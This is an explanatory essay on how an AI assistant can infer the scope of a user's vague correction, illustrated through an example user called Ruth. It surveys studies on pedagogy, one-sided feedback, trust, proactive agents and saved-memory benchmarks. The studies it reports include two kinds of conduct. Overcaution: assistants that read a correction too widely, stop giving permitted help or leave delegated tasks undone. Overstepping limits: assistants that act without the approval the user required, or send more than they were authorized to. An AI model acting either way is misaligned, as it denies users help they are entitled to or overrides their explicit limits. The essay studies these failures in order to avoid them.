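A good teacher picks the examples that best reveal the boundary, rather than choosing them at random. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, tested this with 73 students in a game about guessing a hidden rectangle. Students who played the teacher marked points to help a learner find the rectangle. They strongly preferred the corners for points inside it, and nearly always stayed close to the edges for points outside. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside the rectangle tended to draw a rectangle with those points near its corners. There was no such pattern in the rectangles drawn by other learners,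 who picked points themselves and were told whether each one was inside.

If Ruth were teaching a wide scope, she should therefore use very different examples, such as a rewritten paragraph and a substitute coffee. A single paragraph would be a poor way to teach the assistant to leave everything alone. But Monday's exchange is more like the game in which learners picked the points, because the assistant chose what to do and Ruth told it only that this was out of bounds. So the size principle gives the assistant no reason to favor the narrower scopes.

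People take into account how examples were chosen, but not reliably. According to *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, people generalized less from similar examples when they believed someone had selected them than when they believed the examples had come up at random. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when it was explicit that the examples came from the category in question, though still not consistently.

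An assistant often can't tell whether a user is teaching or just reacting. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare two mistakes. A robot may take people literally when they are trying to teach, or look for a lesson when they are simply doing what they want. They prove that the second mistake never leads to a better result than the first, provided the person and robot share the same goal. By definition, a person who teaches helps a literal-minded robot at least as much as a person who doesn't. When the person isn't teaching, no robot does better than the literal-minded one, so a robot that expects lessons can at best equal it.

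They also used data from 60 people who moved through a grid of colored tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from watching their moves. Two programs then tried to work out from the moves which colors were safe. The one that took people literally did slightly better than the one that expected teaching, even with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people who try to teach don't always do it as the theory predicts. Only 70% of them fit the teaching model better than the literal one.

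The proof doesn't depend on the task, so it applies to typing a complaint as well as to choosing a path through tiles. Unless Ruth makes it clear that she is giving a lesson, the assistant should treat her correction as a reaction and not narrow its scope by assuming she chose the example carefully.

### What "that" refers to

So far, the assistant has known which act Ruth objected to and has only had to work out how far her objection extends. But "that" could refer to any of several things the assistant did on Monday: correcting her spelling, changing her sentences, perhaps cutting a point she cared about, or editing the paragraph without asking.

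An assistant that treated the complaint as a low score for everything it had just done would become more reluctant to correct spelling, even though Ruth had asked for that. People don't normally treat disapproval this way. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people interpret a punishment as a message about what the other person wants, not just as something to avoid.

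The surrounding conversation often shows what the message refers to. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for coding agents that uses recent messages to work out what a correction refers to, and bases any lasting rule on the user's own words. If the meaning or scope remains unclear, the correction does not become an active rule. To interpret Ruth's complaint, the assistant would need at least her original request, a record of the changes it made, and what she did next.

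She then restored her old wording. If she restored only the second paragraph and kept the corrected spelling elsewhere, she was probably not objecting to the spelling corrections. If that paragraph contained a misspelled word, restoring the paragraph also brought back the mistake, and the assistant should not conclude that she wants the word misspelled.

In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues studied this kind of side effect by having 12 people correct a robot arm that was carrying a cup. Someone who pushes the arm down towards the table may tilt the cup by accident. The researchers compared a robot that learned from everything the push changed with one that learned only from whatever it changed most. When both the height and the tilt were wrong at the start, the second robot got closer to the right behavior. When only the height was wrong, the second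 robot preserved the correct tilt better but corrected the height less well. In both tasks, it less often adjusted its behavior in the opposite direction to the one intended.

The equivalent for a written correction is to assume that Ruth objected to the most prominent change, which on Monday was probably the rewriting. This is a reasonable starting point, but it will fail when she objects to something small. For example, she might not mind that the assistant rewrote ten sentences, but object that it changed one figure she had checked with a client.

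Comparing situations is another way to separate the explanations. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), a simulated robot had to learn to avoid a laptop that stood next to a harmless cup. Corrections that moved the robot's path away took it further from both objects, and none of the four models tested learned that only the laptop mattered. When the researchers kept the path fixed and moved the laptop instead, one of the models learned a preference close to the correct one. The researchers generated these corrections themselves, so it is still unclear whether ordinary users would find it natural to correct a robot by rearranging the table.

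Comparisons of this kind come up in Ruth's work without anyone arranging them. If she keeps a similar rewrite in a paragraph that Tom wrote, she can't be objecting to all rewriting. If she also reverses a rewrite in her private notes, her objection doesn't depend on the audience.

The timing of a complaint can also help show what it covers. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) proposes that robots infer what a person wants from when they step in as well as from the correction itself. If Ruth objects as soon as the assistant starts on the second paragraph, before she has any new wording to read, she can't be complaining about the quality of the wording.

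A longer complaint may contain several points with different scopes. If Ruth writes "keep my sentences short, and the launch is in May", she probably wants short sentences in later reports too, while the date matters only in this one. In *Learning What to Keep*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore split feedback into single requirements and decide whether each should last. Prompting models to do this without training them did not consistently improve their later writing compared with storing nothing.

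### How far a correction usually spreads

When the evidence doesn't show how far a correction should reach, a default could help. Zhang and Dragan (2018) studied a physical version of this choice in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*. A person moves a robot arm by hand at one point on its path, and the robot has to guess the rest of the path. It can change only that point or spread the change to the points around it.

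In Zhang and Dragan's simulations, spreading the change widely worked better when there were few objects around, but narrower changes worked better in cluttered scenes, because a wide change also altered the robot's distance from objects unrelated to the correction. They then asked 26 students to teach a real arm to keep a cup near the table and away from a laptop. The students felt that the version that spread their corrections matched their intentions better than the one that changed a single point. It also brought the arm closer to the target behavior, clearly in one of the two test settings and marginally in the other.

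People who correct one point on a path usually want more than that point to change, and the same is probably true of people who correct a paragraph. Ruth had already reversed the edit herself, so her complaint is unlikely to have been about that edit alone. But when an assistant also handles her code, shopping and messages, a correction that spreads widely will affect many actions she was not thinking about. Tasks also lack the obvious order that shows which points on a path are neighbors. Whether the message to Tom is closer to the report than Ruth's code comments are depends on which kind of similarity matters to her.

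### Silence and passing moods

The worked example relied heavily on the five code fixes that Ruth let stand, but she may not have seen them. Suppose she would object to every unwanted fix she noticed but noticed only one in ten. Each fix would then have a 0.9 chance of standing under "everything", and the posterior for that scope would rise from 0.005 to 0.094. The fixes would also be closer to one observation than five if the assistant made them in one batch and Ruth accepted it with a single click. In that case, the posterior for "everything" would be about 0.08.

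Users who notice a problem may not mention it, or may describe it only vaguely. Participants quoted in *Feedback by Design* (2026) often gave chatbots broad instructions such as "Improve the flow", and one said it was hard to explain why a response was wrong. Another said they did not give AI feedback very often. Ruth's silence about a change is better evidence when the assistant knows she looked at it, for example because she edited the next line.

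The mathematical analysis in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that when the agent gets an unambiguous case wrong, the user responds with enough information to identify the right action. Under that assumption, the agent can safely treat silence as approval. But Ruth's three words show only that something was wrong, not what she would have preferred, and the assistant may not be able to infer anything from her silence.

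A correction can also reflect a passing mood, which looks the same on the day as a lasting preference. If the assistant thinks there is a one in five chance that the correction was only a mood, it should reduce its estimate for every later case by a fifth. The probability that Monday's complaint covers the message to Tom would fall from 0.415 to 0.33.

Lasting preferences can change as well. The same analysis assumes they stay constant for a while and then switch, perhaps several times. If Ruth accepts two rewrites in June after rejecting ten in March, an assistant that gives all twelve reactions equal weight will still avoid rewriting. One that allows for switches can take the two acceptances as a sign that her old correction no longer applies, although she might also have been in a hurry and not read the new paragraphs.

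## The costs of reading a correction too widely or too narrowly

Even a careful assistant will sometimes misjudge how widely a correction applies. If it reads Monday's complaint too narrowly and rephrases Ruth's message to Tom, she sees the changes and complains again, so the assistant learns that the complaint applied more widely. If it reads the complaint too widely and doesn't mention the fault in the second function, Ruth doesn't know she missed a warning, so she can't complain. The assistant then has no reason to change and keeps quiet about the next fault too.

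*KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that operate phones, counts the two errors as separate failures. One is acting again after the user has rejected an action. The other is "false passivity", such as doing nothing at the time each morning when the user always checks the weather. The test can count such omissions because its designers decided in advance what the agent should do, but in ordinary use omissions often go unnoticed.

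### Why excessive caution lasts

Computer scientists study this one-sided feedback under the name "apple tasting". An inspector can tell whether an apple is good only by tasting it, so the inspector never finds out about good apples rejected untasted. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) worked out how many mistakes a learner makes under these conditions when it sorts a long series of cases and one of the rules it is considering fits them all. For some sets of rules, a learner that saw every answer would make a limited number of mistakes, however long the series. With one-sided feedback, the number of mistakes for those same sets grows with the square root of the number of cases, so quadrupling the cases roughly doubles the mistakes.

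Psychologists call a similar pattern the hot stove effect. People avoid whatever went badly, so they never discover that they judged it too harshly. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that merely trying something less often after bad results is enough to produce the bias. In his example, an option's results have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the first two results average above zero, but only once more if they don't. Ten more results correct a lucky start much more than one more result corrects an unlucky start. Learners' final averages have a mean of −0.14, and about 59% of them are below zero.

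Better statistical reasoning doesn't remove the problem. Denrell proves that learners who use Bayes' rule are right on average, but that under common assumptions most of them underestimate the option. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (2015) finds that even learners with the best possible strategy often become too pessimistic and rarely too optimistic, and that a more hopeful strategy would earn them less. Some lasting timidity may therefore result from sensible caution. However, those learners could find out only by acting, while an assistant can also ask the user.

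Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, produced something much like an over-wide correction in an experiment with 101 people. Participants played beekeepers who decided, hive by hive, whether to collect honey. The bees differed in four features, and only those with a certain combination of two, such as stripes and double wings, were dangerous. One group learned whether each hive was dangerous, while the other learned this only for the hives they approached. In a later test, the first group chose correctly 81.5% of the time and the second 71.5%. People in the second group relied more on a single feature, for example by avoiding every striped bee, so they passed up safe hives. The second group did not earn significantly less, partly because a few people in the first group approached nearly every hive and got stung.

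Ruth might object only to having her own prose rewritten. An assistant that took her correction as an objection to any change in her prose would stop correcting her page numbers, and one that took it as an objection to all rewriting would stop polishing text she didn't write.

Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task on a computer. The simulated learner became too cautious when its own choices determined which hives it got feedback about, but not when it got the same amount of feedback about randomly chosen hives. Its excess caution therefore came from a lack of feedback about the hives it avoided, rather than from too little feedback overall.

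### What a repeated fault costs

If an assistant reads a correction too narrowly, the user can complain again, but by then they may trust the assistant less. Oh and colleagues had 30 people read four logs, each covering a simulated week with an assistant. On Days 2, 4 and 7, participants rated how much they would trust it, from 1 to 5. The assistant's work was correct throughout, and only its level of initiative varied. In one log, a language learner tells the assistant on the first day always to get confirmation before adding a review session or reminder. It asks first on Day 2, but on Day 4 it adds both without asking. The additions don't clash with anything in the calendar, but the assistant has ignored the instruction.

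Average trust fell by 1.86 points when an assistant departed from a user preference it had respected, and rose by 1.27 when an assistant returned to the preferred behavior. When an assistant followed the preference, departed from it, and then followed it again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the last action as appropriate (4.71). One participant commented that nothing guaranteed the assistant would not repeat its earlier behavior.

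Too little initiative also reduced trust. One participant stopped trusting an assistant that twice asked for approval after the user had told it not to. But participants tolerated this error better than the opposite one. They compared an assistant that did complete work at the wrong initiative level with one that had the right level but made small omissions. They chose the assistant with the right level in 68.3% of comparisons when the user wanted to approve actions first, but in only 15.0% when the user had delegated them. In both cases, they preferred the assistant that asked in most comparisons. One reason may be that a user can fix an omission in a proposal before anything happens.

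The participants were a narrow group, since 24 of the 30 were students and all were familiar with language models. They judged an imaginary user's week, and the questionnaire reminded them of their earlier trust ratings, which may have influenced the later ones. The users in the logs stated their preferences outright, and an assistant that breaks an explicit rule may lose more trust than one that misjudges how far "stop doing that" extends. The study also could not measure what users lose when an assistant silently withholds help, because participants saw everything the assistant did or failed to do.

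Agents often choose the wrong level of initiative even when the user has stated a preference. In simulations by Oh and colleagues, the best of nine models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, chose the preferred level in 52.4% of tasks. The others did so in 39 to 51%. The models ran with reasoning switched off, but more reasoning made little difference to the one model the researchers tested this way. In many of the errors, the agents did too little. When users had delegated an action, the agents ended 77% of those tasks without a valid attempt to carry it out.

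### What withheld help costs

Users may lose useful help if an assistant stops making unrequested suggestions. In *Need Help?* (2024), such suggestions raised the share of test cases that programmers passed by about 12 to 18%, compared with an assistant that only answered in a chat. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, 66% of participants said that unrequested suggestions helped them finish tasks faster.

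A correction applied too widely may remove only part of this help, but the user may value that part. One writer in *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) felt that unrequested ideas for themes invaded "my territory", yet appreciated suggestions about phrasing. If this writer had objected to an idea and the assistant had stopped all text suggestions, the phrasing help would have gone too. *ProAgent* (2025) describes a user who wanted price comparisons for electronics but not for cheap everyday items. If this user objected to a comparison of two brands of soap and the assistant stopped all price comparisons, the user could lose a useful one when buying a phone. People may not recognize such losses. *ProAgent* also notes that users who mark the moments when they want help may miss some, and still find the help useful when they see it.

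Some designers deliberately accept these losses. *REMORA* (2026) presents a memory assistant that stays silent unless it can infer a need and find usable evidence. Its designers argue that repeated interruption makes people switch such assistants off and lose all of the help. They have not yet measured how much worse an unwanted reminder is than a missed one.

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019) suggests the opposite for a different assistant, software that looks for meeting requests in email. Both versions tested were right half the time, but one was designed to avoid false alarms and the other to avoid misses. According to *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), people who expected fewer false alarms accepted the software less than people who expected fewer misses. A false alarm about a meeting may take only a glance to dismiss, while a missed request means the user has to search the email.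 A quiet suggestion can therefore be worth the risk of being wrong even when an unrequested action is not.

### When to ask about a doubtful case

The assistant can weigh a doubtful case with a version of the earlier rule for acting or asking. Let *q* be the probability that the correction covers the new case, *D* the cost of breaking the correction, and *a* the cost of asking. Acting without asking costs *qD* on average, so the assistant should go ahead only if:

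*qD* < *a*

Suppose *D* is 20 minutes and *a* is one minute, since Ruth has to look at the proposed change before she answers. The assistant should then ask whenever *q* is above 1/20, or 0.05. The table uses the probabilities from the worked example about Monday's complaint.

| New case | *q* | Average cost of acting, *qD* | What the correction calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report's third paragraph | 1 | 20 minutes | Leave it alone |
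| The message to Tom | 0.415 | 8.3 minutes | Ask |
| The second function | 0.005 | 0.1 minutes | No question |
| The second function, if Ruth notices only one fix in ten | 0.094 | 1.9 minutes | Ask |

The last two rows differ only in how likely Ruth was to have noticed the five earlier code fixes, and that difference determines whether a question is worth a minute of her time.

The result also depends on *D*. Restoring a few sentences might take Ruth one minute. If *D* were only that minute, rephrasing the message would lose her 0.415 minutes on average, and the assistant should do it without asking. The trust ratings are a reason to set *D* higher, because people rated the assistant much lower even when its unauthorized action did no damage. Nobody has converted lost trust into minutes, so the value of 20 is only an illustration.

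As before, asking must also be better than doing nothing. The help saves Ruth *b* minutes only if the correction doesn't cover the case, so a question is worthwhile only when (1 − *q*)*b* is greater than *a*. To justify a question about the message to Tom, the rephrasing would have to save her at least 1.7 minutes. No saving would justify a question about the report's third paragraph, because Ruth has already answered it.

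### A gap in a correction is not a permission

The rule only determines whether Monday's complaint is a reason to hold back. In the example, the substitute coffee has the same *q* as the second function, because only the reading "everything" covers it. But the complaint doesn't authorize the purchase just because it was about something else. The assistant still needs a reason to think Ruth has agreed to spend money on another brand. Without one, it should ask her, as it would have if she had never complained.

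Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, make a similar distinction between needing something and being allowed to buy it. An assistant that sees a trip in the calendar and finds that supplies are missing has grounds to remind the user, but not to buy the supplies. Permissions can also be narrow. In one of their scenarios, the assistant was authorized by the user's files to send only the words "kitchen sneakers". One model sent exactly that, and the human judge accepted it. Another added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the judge marked the message as excessive.

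The simulated users in the study by Oh and colleagues separate permissions in the same way. The most permissive shopper lets the agent place a specified £160 order for a monitor and cable. But if the wrong cable arrives or the price drops, the agent must get separate approval before submitting a claim.

### Revising a correction

New reactions can narrow or widen the scope of a correction. Suppose the assistant offers to rephrase the message to Tom and Ruth accepts. If she would accept such an offer 80% of the time when she meant only the report, but 20% when she meant more, *q* falls from 0.415 to 0.15. A second acceptance lowers it to 0.04, just below the threshold for asking. Even then, the assistant should be slow to rephrase her messages unasked. Ruth may have accepted both changes because she saw them first, in which case her acceptances show only that she welcomes suggestions.

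*Having Lunch Now* (2025) recommends checking such revisions with the user. If an agent proposes a task for five o'clock and the user replies that they commute then, the agent could update its model of their routine once they confirm the change. In Ruth's case, one question after the second acceptance would settle whether the assistant may stop asking about messages.

Reading a correction too widely produces no such reactions, so the assistant has to look for these mistakes itself. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses a method from apple tasting, in which the learner occasionally checks a random case that its rule says to skip. An assistant should not do at random what Ruth has forbidden, but it can mention something it held back, and only where it doubts that the correction applies. In a weekly summary, it might say that it noticed two faults in the code and left them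 alone, which takes less of her attention than two separate interruptions.

To do this, the assistant needs to record when it did nothing. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) has the learner write a star instead of an answer whenever it receives no feedback. An assistant could likewise mark each withheld suggestion as "unknown". If it counted Ruth's lack of complaint as approval, every week of silence would make it more confident in a reading it had never tested.

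Some corrections should also expire. If Ruth meant only this report, the restriction can end when she sends it. Existing software varies in how long a refusal lasts. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined the code of twelve open-source projects for AI companions and assistants. In the companion N.E.K.O, declining a game only delays the next invitation. The assistant Leon uses a model to judge whether the reply was a refusal and, if so, makes similar suggestions less often. The companion Miru adds the user's reactions to its record of the relationship, and the researchers found no code that shows this record to the user. Unlike a delay, which ends by itself, a hidden record could influence the companion for months without the user being able to correct it.

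A fixed expiry date suits a declined game better than an objection to an email sent without approval. If the user still objects when the date passes, the assistant repeats the fault and may lose trust that is slow to return. When a correction expires, it is safer for the assistant to suggest the action before taking it again. Ruth can then say whether she still objects, and if she does, she has lost only a minute.

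Users sometimes impose a wide restriction themselves. One woman interviewed by Feng and colleagues made her companion read-only after it changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. The restriction also blocked edits she might have wanted. Even if the agent infers that she meant something narrower, it should not work around the limit, but it could tell her what the limit has blocked and let her decide whether to change it.

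### Stepping down instead of stopping

An assistant can often respect a correction and still help by taking less initiative. The best evidence for this comes from Pei and colleagues, who had 20 people judge 8,000 responses from ten models in 400 invented scenarios. In each scenario, an agent watches events in someone's life and decides whether to step in. The judges rejected 3,575 responses. In 61% of these the agent had acted too early or gone too far, and in about 6% it had wrongly done nothing. But these agents had received no corrections, so the figures don't measure how often an agent stays silent after a complaint.

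In 238 cases, an agent acted at the right time but went too far. In 75% of them, another model had offered a reminder or prepared something at the same point, and the judge had accepted it. A smaller step would often have met a real need. An agent that responded to the rejection by doing nothing next time would withhold that kind of help.

The comparison doesn't prove that an agent told to take less initiative would produce a good reminder, since the accepted responses came from other models. The scenarios were also artificial, each response had a single judge, and the judges had similar backgrounds. Some users would find even a reminder intrusive. If Ruth objects to suggestions as well as changes, the assistant has to stop making suggestions too.

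A reminder also has to contain enough to be useful. Of the well-timed reminders that judges rejected, 53% offered too little help. Judges accepted 59% of reminders when the agent had read relevant records or files first, but only 41% when it had not. If the assistant said only that "there may be other problems in this file", Ruth would have to find the fault in the second function herself. The assistant should name the function, explain which dates it gets wrong, and have a fix ready in case she wants it.

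## Teaching a model to apply a correction only where it is relevant

After an assistant decides how far a correction should reach, its language model still has to apply the correction only within that scope. Either developers train the model on the correction, which changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), or the assistant saves the correction as text and adds it to the prompt, which the model reads before each answer.

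Putting a correction in the prompt is quicker than training the model on it, and easier to reverse. Ruth's assistant could save "no unrequested rewriting" and delete it the next day. But if every prompt includes every saved correction, the model has to identify the relevant ones each time. Training avoids this growing list of corrections, but it can also change how the model handles unrelated requests.

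### Turning one sentence into training data

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) is an early paper on this problem. One of its examples is the instruction "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", which a model might wrongly apply to messages to friends. The paper's training method, C3PO, starts from a single sentence of such feedback and has three steps.

The first step is to generate requests. GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, lists categories of request where the feedback might apply, then writes requests within the feedback's scope. It also writes near-scope requests, which resemble the in-scope ones but should get the usual answer. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection. The table shows examples for feedback that tells the model to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone.

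| Group | Example request | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Write a basic queue class in Python | Only the code |
| Near scope | Is Python or Julia more popular for processing language? | The usual answer |
| Out of scope | When did the Haitian Revolution begin? | The usual answer |

In the second step, the researchers build preference pairs. The model answers each in-scope request as it normally would, then revises its answer to follow the feedback. The revised answer becomes the preferred one and the original the rejected one, so nobody has to write or rate examples. For the other two groups of requests, the researchers record the model's usual answers.

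The third step trains the model. For the preference pairs, C3PO uses direct preference optimization, a standard method that minimizes this loss:

preference loss = −log σ( log [π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)] − log [π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)] )

Here *y*⁺ is the revised answer and *y*⁻ the original one. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under the model before training, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the original, the loss falls to 0.22.

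Nothing in this loss keeps the model from changing elsewhere, so C3PO adds two terms:

total loss = preference loss (in scope) + λ₁ × imitation loss (out of scope) + λ₂ × imitation loss (near scope)

The imitation loss is −log π(*y*), where *y* is the usual answer the researchers recorded. It rises when the model becomes less likely to give that answer. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the training protects the old behavior.

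Stephan and colleagues also calculate that, at one setting of the preference loss, completely successful training would make the model immediately give the answers it previously gave after revising. C3PO therefore can't teach a correction that the original model misunderstands, because the revised answers would contain the misunderstanding.

### Adherence and overgeneralization

The researchers wrote 50 pieces of feedback and had GPT-4 write another 50. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on each one separately. GPT-4 (or a simple rule, for things like length) compared each answer with the original model's answer and scored how much better it followed the feedback, from −1 to 1. Adherence is the average score on requests the feedback applies to. Overgeneralization is the average absolute score on all other requests.

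| Method | Adherence in scope | Change outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Training to imitate the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Imitating revised answers in scope and usual answers elsewhere | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| Preference pairs alone | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

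Putting the feedback in the prompt gave the best adherence, but it changed answers where the feedback didn't apply about three quarters as much as answers where it did. C3PO kept 83% of that adherence and cut the change to unrelated answers by 70%. Its two imitation terms were essential, since training on preference pairs alone changed unrelated answers as much as prompting did. Asking the model to first reason about whether the feedback was relevant halved the overgeneralization but reduced adherence by about 40%.

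Some of C3PO's remaining 0.150 may be due to chance, because two answers from the same model often differ a little and the measure counts every difference. Protecting the old behavior more strictly was not better, because adherence inside the scope fell substantially when the model had to match all of the original's word-by-word probabilities outside it.

Users make more than one correction, so the researchers also tried combining them. C3PO stores each correction as a small set of adjustments to the model's weights. In ten trials, adding together the adjustments for two pieces of feedback left both adherence and overgeneralization almost unchanged. Ruth might make fifty corrections in a year, some of them contradictory, and this test is too small to show whether combining them all would work.

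A bigger difficulty is that Stephan and colleagues designed their feedback to apply in particular contexts, which their examples name, while "Stop doing that" names no context. If Ruth's complaint went through C3PO, GPT-4 would have to guess which requests it covers. If GPT-4 listed her messages to colleagues as near-scope, the imitation loss would train the model to keep rephrasing them. The assistant would first need to infer the scope from her other reactions. It could then leave doubtful cases out of all three groups, so the training data would not include guesses about them.

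Some later work on training from written feedback addresses a different problem. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that methods usually reduce a comment to a single score and lose most of its content. They train a model on responses paired with the comments those responses received, then have it generate the kind of responses that get positive comments. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders training methods by how much of the feedback they keep, from whole critiques down to one number. Keeping the words matters for scope because a low score for a rewritten paragraph can't include a limit such as "but only in my reports", though even a user who writes a full critique may not say where it stops applying.

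### Ignoring what does not matter

Commercial assistants rely heavily on prompting. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trend towards simple designs that insert saved information about the user into the model's instructions for each new conversation. The model then has to detect when a saved preference is irrelevant.

In the benchmark from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, January 2026), people were much better than the models at judging how much a saved preference should affect an answer. Each item pairs a request with a saved preference. Depending on the item, the right choice is to ignore the preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate the answer. For example, if someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to fall asleep to, the model should ignore the preference. The table shows how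 often people and models chose correctly.

| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

The models did badly at ignoring preferences that didn't apply, even though they were instructed to judge whether each one did. When several preferences were saved at once, people classified all of them correctly in 73% of cases, while no model did so in more than 6%.

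Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable base models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, perhaps because they pay closer attention to everything in the prompt. The three larger models fit this pattern, with scores falling from 38% to 12%. But Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest, did worst. Four models from three developers are too few to establish a trend.

### Applying and misapplying preferences

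*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models apply a user's saved preferences only where they suit the task. Models write formal messages, such as a letter to a tax official, for ten invented users, each with five saved style preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis or bold type. Bold type may suit the letter, but jokes don't. The paper measures how often a model applies preferences that suit the task (the appropriate application rate) and how often it applies ones that don't (the misapplication rate). It measures both because a model could avoid misapplying preferences by never using any.

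Yoon and colleagues also tested a prompt that told models to use suitable preferences and suppress unsuitable ones.

| Model | Misapplied, usual prompt | Misapplied, selective prompt | Applied appropriately, usual prompt | Applied appropriately, selective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
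| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

Every model could recall all of the preferences when asked, so forgetting can't explain the errors. Preferences for emojis and nicknames were especially hard to suppress in formal messages, perhaps because models treat them as simple instructions about wording.

Following preferences well doesn't have to mean overusing them. The four models in the table apply suitable preferences almost equally often, yet Gemini 3 Pro applies unsuitable ones twice as often as GPT-5.2. Yoon and colleagues report that models which follow preferences more closely also misapply them more often, and the two rates have a correlation of about 0.5 across all ten models they tested. But the correlation is close to zero without Mistral 7B, which applied few preferences of any kind.

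Comparing versions of the same model gives better evidence for the link. In two model families, turning on step-by-step reasoning raised both rates. When the researchers also used the selective prompt in one of those families, reasoning improved both rates. Reasoning about how to satisfy every saved preference will lead a model to use more of them, but reasoning about which ones fit may help it use the right ones.

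### The same request in two situations

Newer models still have trouble when the circumstances change. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, September 2026) tested eight models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same saved preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. They can afford hand-poured coffee in the first situation, but in the second they have only enough credit for coffee from a self-service urn.

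Seven of the eight models got both situations right in 54 to 66% of pairs when they chose from four prepared replies. Success fell to between 3.6 and 18.3% when they wrote their own answers, and they usually used the preference in both situations. Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the cheaper coffee from the prepared replies, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and find another shop later. These scores leave out answers that offered both options, though offering both can be sensible when the situation is unclear.

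A stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's success in writing answers from 17.9% to 26.8%, but the model still applied the preference in both situations in 54% of pairs.

Lu and colleagues also show why filtering memories by topic can't solve this problem. An automatic relevance check marked the preference as relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs, because a preference about coffee, for example, is on topic for any task involving coffee, whatever the budget. A topic check would likewise retrieve Ruth's correction for any editing task, including one where she has asked for a rewrite.

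### What happens when memory is added

Another benchmark, *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), shows how much irrelevant memories affect models' answers. It has 1,700 test questions based on long conversations by 20 speakers. Adding a memory system to the models lowered their scores by 26.2 to 61.1%.

About half of these questions test whether a model gives repetitive answers, which has little to do with scope. The questions unrelated to the user's interests are more informative. On these, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with a simple system that searched past conversations, and 38.0 with one that built summaries of the user. More elaborate systems generally did worse.

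Hu and colleagues trace the problem to two stages. Memory systems retrieved entries even when none were relevant. The models then gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. This helps explain how a complaint about a report might make an assistant hold back on a code repair, although the benchmark did not test such a case.

*PersistBench* tests 18 models with saved memories placed directly in the prompt. In 200 of its cases, memories from one part of life could affect the answer to an unrelated question. The median model failed 53% of these, and failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3. In another 200 cases, a saved belief or identity could make the model agree with the user when it should have answered objectively. The median failure rate on these was 97.8%.

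These failure rates are higher than they would be in typical conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find cases that made models fail, and counted a case as failed if any of three answers failed. A median of 53% by this count corresponds to a failure rate between 22 and 53% for single answers, depending on how much the cases differ in difficulty. But the memories clearly mattered, because swapping them at random between cases reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 12.

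### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to show the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried including only those whose similarity to the request exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60% cut failures caused by unrelated memories from 50% to zero, but increased failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Having another language model select the memories had smaller effects, reducing the first kind of failure from 50% to 31% and increasing the second from 19% to 27%.

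Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off. They tested five ways of checking or condensing memories after retrieval. The more effective ones improved scores by up to 20%, but often lowered performance on a separate memory test, by up to 8.5%. Others barely affected performance on that test but improved scores by at most 6.7%.

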